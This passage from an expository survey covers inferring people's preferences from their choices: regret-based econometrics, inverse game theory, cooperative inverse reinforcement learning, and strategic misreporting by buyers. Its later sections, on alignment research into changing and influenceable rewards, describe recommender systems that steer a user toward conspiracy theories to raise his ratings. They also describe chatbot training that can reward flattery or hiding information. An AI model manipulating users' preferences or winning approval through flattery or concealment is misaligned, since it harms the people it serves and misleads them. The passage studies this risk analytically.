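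Nobody outside these companies knew what a click was worth to them, so the study can't show that the estimates were right. It also assumes that a click's value stayed the same all week. If a click lost half its value on Wednesday and the advertiser lowered its bids to match, the method could misclassify a sensible response as experimentation. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that changing values may explain a few listings where the advertiser seemed to bid more than a click was worth.

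Experiments can check the estimates, because the experimenter decides what winning is worth to each player. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) adapted the method to experimental bidders by computing the regret for every value from 1 to 60 and choosing the value with the least regret. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) then applied quantal response to regret, assuming that players tend towards low regret but don't always reach the minimum. In an ad-auction experiment and a set of two-player games, this method recovered the known values significantly more precisely than the least-regret method or methods based on Nash equilibrium. Evidently, the true value often leaves the player with some regret.

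We can infer much less from low regret in Ana's case, because she has only two options and no prices to compare. Let $g$ be the average advantage of cycling over the bus, including any company. If she can't predict Ben's plans in the morning, her regret in spring is $0.4g$ for not always cycling, or $-0.6g$ for not always taking the bus. Zero regret would mean she was indifferent. If we allow regret of up to 0.22, $g$ could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.55 in spring and from −0.24 to 2.20 in autumn. These ranges overlap, so her preference may not have changed.

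### When mistakes help the observer

An observer can use Ana's mistakes to infer how much worse one option is than another, which he could never do if she always chose the better one. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, study this in games where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before responding. For example, a bus company that announces its fares in advance is a leader, and Ana is a follower.

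In one of their examples, option A is worth 0.9 to the follower and option B is worth 1, whatever the leader does. A perfect follower always picks B, and would do so even if A were worth 0. If the follower instead chooses by softmax with a consistency parameter of 7.6, which earlier researchers estimated from experiments with people, it picks A 32% of the time. The log-odds of B against A are then 0.76, and dividing by 7.6 gives the 0.1 difference in value.

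The leader has good reason to want this information. One of the leader's options earns 1.1 if the follower picks B but loses 99 if the follower picks A. The other earns 0.9 if the follower picks B and 100 if the follower picks A. The first option is slightly better against a perfect follower, who picks B. Against the noisy follower, the first option loses about 31 on average, while the second earns about 32.

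Wu and colleagues prove that a leader with $m$ options can recover all the differences in the follower's utilities by trying $m$ suitable strategies, if the leader sees the exact probability of each response. This holds for any number $n$ of follower options, because the response probabilities for each strategy give $n-1$ log-odds and there are $m(n-1)$ differences to find. If the leader sees only individual choices, the number of trials needed also grows as the least likely response becomes rarer. Earlier methods for perfectly rational followers could need exponentially many trials in the worst case.

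Too much noise would remove the benefit, since a follower who picked at random would reveal nothing. The result also depends on the strong assumptions that the follower obeys the softmax rule, and that the leader knows the consistency parameter and is free to choose which strategies to try. Experimental estimates of the parameter range from about 4 to 16. If the true value were 16 and the leader assumed 7.6, the leader would infer differences in utility about twice as large as the real ones. Wu and colleagues report that their method also worked under some departures from softmax, but they tested it only on synthetic games. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) uses the same kind of noisy follower in games with continuous actions.

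The follower also sees the leader's strategy before choosing, so the leader knows what the follower expects. An observer of Ana and Ben doesn't know what either expects, because the two choose at the same time and each has to guess what the other will do.

Imperfect agents can also help when they differ in skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) considers an observer who watches one perfect expert and several weaker ones, such as racing drivers from professionals to trainees. The observer knows an upper limit on how much value each weaker expert loses compared with the perfect one. Suppose the perfect expert chooses action 1, which shows only that action 1 is at least as good as action 2. If a weaker expert chooses action 2 and loses at most 0.3, the reward for action 1 must be between 0 and 0.3 higher than the reward for action 2.

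A weaker expert therefore narrows the feasible reward set only if it behaves differently from the best expert and performs nearly as well. An expert adds nothing if it copies the best one exactly or if there is no useful limit on its possible loss. Estimating the narrower set also takes more data than estimating the set for a single expert.

The result assumes that the experts all want the same thing and that each faces the task separately, so it doesn't apply directly to people whose rewards depend on each other. It is also hard to see how the observer would know the limits on the experts' losses without already knowing a good deal about the reward. A racing team could compare lap times, but only because it already knows that drivers want to be fast. The observer has no such measure for Ana and Carla's commutes, and if Carla takes the bus when Ana cycles, she may just like the bus more.

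## When the observed agent responds to the observer

People may change what they do when they know someone is watching. Suppose Ana's employer counts bicycles for a month to decide whether to build a bike shed. If Ana wants the shed, she may cycle on mornings when she would rather take the bus, and an observer who ignores this will overestimate how much she enjoys cycling. Her choices depend partly on what she expects the observer to do with them, so the observer is one of the interacting agents.

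### Acting in order to teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the case where the observer and the observed agent share a goal. A person and a robot play a Markov game in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Both therefore do better if the robot learns what she wants, which gives her a reason to teach it. For example, if she wants coffee in the morning, the robot should learn to make her coffee, not to want coffee itself.

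Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from her. But making a cup of coffee as efficiently as possible doesn't show a robot where the spare coffee is. In one of the paper's examples, the person makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot starts out treating every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If $\theta$ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples:

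| She makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Acting alone, she would make two staples. As a teacher, she makes one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.10 later. In the best solution she does this whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone acting alone would do so only at 0.5. An observer who sees one of each and assumes she is acting alone will conclude that she is indifferent, when she may value one item almost a quarter more than the other.

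Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated demonstrators moving around a grid, using 500 different reward functions. The robot learned more from teachers, who chose instructive paths, than from demonstrators who simply collected as much reward as possible. In one map, the reward-collecting demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the teacher also visited the second-best. The robot learned best when it expected a moderate amount of noise in the demonstrator's choices. If it expected perfect choices, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the teacher could not show the robot which one was correct. The simulated teachers knew how the robot learned, which a real person might not.

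Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve such games, which also works when the person isn't fully rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the person still taught the robot, and the robot earned her more reward when it interpreted her behaviour as teaching.

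### Mistaking a teacher for a non-teacher, and the reverse

A robot often can't know whether a person is teaching it or simply pursuing their own goals. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call the first kind of person "pedagogic" and the second "literal", and name each robot after the kind of person it expects. They ask whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one or the reverse.

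In their example, a robot knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to walk on either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot gives grass an even chance of being allowed, and then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it lowers that probability to one third. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it lowers the probability to zero, which is a serious error if the person was just going for a walk. A robot that mistakes a pedagogic person for a literal one is only less certain than it could be.

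Milli and Dragan prove that this holds for any game in which the person and the robot share a payoff. Let $U_{PL}$ be the shared payoff when a pedagogic person meets a literal robot, and label the other three pairs in the same way, with the person's letter first. Then

$$U_{PP} \ge U_{PL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}$$

The first and last steps hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the person it expects. The middle step holds because, with a literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as a non-teacher. So a literal robot with a teacher never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a non-teacher.

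They tested this on demonstrations from 60 people, collected for an earlier study. Each person walked through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours could be safe or take away 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants only collected points for themselves, while others also earned the points a learner scored after watching them. As predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Less expectedly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, although that difference was not significant.

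One reason is that people told to teach didn't all teach as the model assumes. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the non-teachers, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the model 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one. People must have departed from the model in other ways too.

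When the pedagogic robot used a mixture of the two models, it predicted the teachers' moves far better, but its inferences didn't improve. Milli and Dragan construct a small data set to show how a model can predict better and infer worse. But the observer in that example also has the wrong prior, treating two rewards as equally likely when one occurs twice as often as the other. The less accurate model happens to offset this error. With the right prior, the more accurate model would also give the better inferences.

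### Reasons to mislead

Ana's interests may also conflict with the observer's. Suppose a bike-hire company sets next month's price according to how often she rides this month. A ride is worth 2.20 more to her than the bus, but she expects each one to cost her 1.00 later through higher prices, measured in the same units. With $\beta = 1$, her log-odds of cycling are 1.20, so she rides on 77% of days instead of 90%. A company that ignores her reasoning will underestimate her preference for cycling by almost half.

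This resembles the problem of Ana's stiff legs, where her choices also reflected consequences for later days, but now those consequences depend on the observer's rule. The company could add the 1.00 back if it knew what she expected, but if she realised this, she would have reason to change her behaviour again. In Bayes's theorem, the probability of a choice given her utilities, $p(c \mid u)$, therefore depends on what she thinks the observer will do with that choice. Data from before she knew about the pricing rule may not show how she behaves afterwards.

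Misleading behaviour can still carry some information. In the model of *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (2024), buyers who value a product highly sometimes pose as buyers who don't, if posing is cheap enough. They do it as often as they can without losing the seller's trust in the signal.

For example, suppose three quarters of the hire company's customers are enthusiasts who would pay €100 for a season pass, and the rest would pay €60. The company offers the pass for €60 to anyone who rode little during a trial month. If every enthusiast rode little, the company would earn more by charging everybody €100. If half of them do, 60% of the customers who rode little are enthusiasts, and the company earns an average of €60 per customer in this group at either price, so it can keep offering the discount. Anyone who rode a lot is still certain to be an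 enthusiast. But riding little lowers the probability that a customer is an enthusiast only from 75% to 60%, rather than to zero as it would if nobody were pretending.

Economists call this problem the *ratchet effect*. A buyer who reveals that she would pay more faces higher prices later, so she hides her willingness to pay. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) finds that this can eliminate any gain from adjusting prices over time, in which case the seller does best to post all its prices in advance. The effect may not arise if, for example, the goods are substitutes.

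Buyers may also hide which product they like. *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (2023) describes an experiment by Hillenbrand and Hippel in which buyers who knew that a seller was learning from their choices sometimes accepted a product that suited them less, in the hope of a lower price. Buyers who ignore how their purchases affect later prices reveal more about themselves and pay higher prices as a result.

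One remedy is to collect data in a way that gives people no reason to pretend. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method by Liu and co-authors in which the seller first sets prices at random, ignoring what buyers report about themselves, so buyers lose nothing by reporting honestly. Later the seller uses the reports but corrects for the distortion it expects, which requires knowing how costly it is for buyers to distort them.

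This works best when each buyer comes only once. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) points out that a new buyer has no reason to pretend if the seller learns only from previous buyers. Ana hires a bike every month, so she would have a reason to look uninterested even during the random phase. The same paper cites evidence that bidders behave strategically in search advertising auctions, the kind Nekipelov and colleagues used to infer the value of a click. If advertisers bid low to keep future prices down, a method that uses only each week's clicks and costs will underestimate that value.

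### An observer who changes what the agent wants

An observer who acts on his inferences may also change the preferences he is trying to learn. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. It has states $s$ and actions $a$, as before, but the actions now belong to the system that is learning about the person. It also has a set of *cognitive states* $\theta$, each with its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition rule

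$$T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$$

gives the probability of the next situation and the person's next cognitive state together, so the system's actions can change both.

A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges an action, such as her beliefs and moods, so it can change even when her tastes don't. Each $R_\theta$ can also assign a value to what happens while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, Ana can have a view now about what should happen to her if she comes to hate cycling.

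In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

| Bob's state | Rating of being shown conspiracy content | Rating of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | +10 |
| Influenced | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the system tries to maximise Bob's ratings as he gives them. If it shows him conspiracy content at every step, the first rating is −100 and every later one is +100. The ratings total 0 over two steps, compared with 20 for doing nothing, and 100 over three steps, compared with 30. The system therefore does better by influencing him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

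The system may infer Bob's preferences correctly at every moment and still turn him into someone the original Bob would have hated to become. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective. They also prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person's average rating can be higher after the change than before it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

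Using Bob's initial reward function throughout seems safer, because the system gains nothing from improving his later ratings. If he starts in his natural state, it leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy content. If he lost interest, it would draw him back in, because it still evaluates outcomes by his old preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". Relearning his preferences each month might not help, since the system would have kept him asking for more.

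A system that optimizes a person's initial reward function can even change the person so that they no longer hold it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him afterward, although he then rates each step −10.

### Eight objectives

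Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences a system should serve.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment's rating by the person as she is then | Favours making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The whole history as the person judges it at the end | Favours influencing Bob even over a single step |
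| Initial reward | The whole history as she would have judged it at the start | Locks in old preferences, or makes Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts | Ratings by the person she would have become without the system | Can still push Derek into poetry, and rules out improving on the natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time ratings, without altering how her preferences would have developed | Often permits only doing nothing |
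| Myopic reward | The next rating only | Favours clickbait, and can't pursue long-term benefits |
| Privileged reward | Ratings by one reward function that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | See below | Often permits only doing nothing |

ParetoUD stands for "Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable". A policy is unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. It is also Pareto-efficient if no other unambiguously desirable policy scores better under one of those reward functions and at least as well under all the others. Requiring both protects every possible version of Bob, but natural Bob rejects any policy that shows him conspiracy content, so the system has to do nothing.

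Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but it is not a general solution. A short-sighted system will choose clickbait because it doesn't account for the later loss of users' trust. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons. Carroll and colleagues also compare the usual training of chatbots to the final-reward objective, because people judge each response after reading it. The training can therefore favour responses that win approval through flattery or by hiding information.

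We can't tell which objective is right from the numbers in Bob's table alone. In another of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and a digital trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired she rates a nudge −100, but once energetic she rates it +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but all her numbers are the same as his, so any objective that depends only on these numbers has to treat the two cases alike.

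### Measured effects

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Outside a model, the best way to make that comparison is a randomised experiment. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews several studies of digital platforms, though most measure something other than preferences.

In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing which posts appeared in users' feeds changed the emotions they expressed in their own posts. The change may have been in their mood or only in their writing, and a sample this large can detect an effect too small to matter to any one person. In another experiment, which focused more on attitudes, researchers randomly chose some people to deactivate Facebook before the 2018 American election. These people read less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater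 well-being. This is close to the comparison Carroll and colleagues have in mind, but people who read less news also have different information, so their values may not have changed.

Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that recommender systems make people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied. Similarly, people who used generative AI for creative work did better individually, but their work became less varied collectively. Both results could occur even if nobody's tastes changed. A recommender changes which options people see, and writers who accept suggestions from the same assistant will produce similar text whatever they like to read.

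A more direct test would be to turn the system off and see whether its effect lasts. Suppose a travel app recommended cycling to half of a company's staff, chosen at random, and then stopped. If those people still cycled more than the others months later, with the same routes and colleagues, the app would have had a lasting effect. The experimenter would still have to find out whether their tastes had changed or they had only learned that the ride was shorter than they thought.

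### Limits on influence and changes people endorse

Kanwal and Tran regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and want designers to govern it. They propose constraints on any system that tries to improve someone's well-being. One of them limits how far the system may move her preferences from a baseline:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

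Here $\theta_t$ is her preference state at time $t$, $\pi$ is the system's policy, $\pi_0$ is the baseline policy, $d$ is a distance measure and $B$ is the total influence allowed. A second limit applies to each step, so that change can't happen too fast.

As written, the formula compares only averages. A system with an even chance of making Ana love cycling or hate it could leave her average preference unchanged and pass the test. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would fix this. Choosing the baseline is harder, because whoever chooses it also decides which changes are acceptable. If the baseline is inaction, a strict limit stops both the recommender from influencing Bob and the trainer from helping Diana. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor, and they accept that inaction is the wrong standard for someone with an addiction.

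Another of their constraints requires the person to endorse what happened when she looks back on it. This allows for growth, since someone may resent piano practice as a child and be glad of it later. By itself, though, it has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because Bob, once influenced, would endorse his own transformation. A further constraint forbids the system from making the person's factual beliefs less accurate. This can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's using information that isn't in their ratings, because conspiracy theories make his beliefs less accurate and a nudge to exercise need not affect hers. It wouldn't help with a change that involves no false beliefs, such as an app gradually giving Ana a taste for cycling.

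In that case, whether Ana wanted to change seems important. In spring she might say that she wants to become someone who enjoys cycling, and ask the app to push her. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such a wish directly, because its reward functions score situations and actions but not the move from one reward function to another. Adding this ability would let the app distinguish a change she had asked for from one she would merely accept afterwards. It wouldn't settle Diana's case, because she doesn't want the nudge when she is tired.

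Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would judge a general-purpose assistant by the standards of a good assistant instead of by the user's preferences at any particular time. On this view, which influence is acceptable depends partly on the system's role. Ana might expect a trainer she hired to keep urging her to cycle, but object if a bus timetable app did the same.
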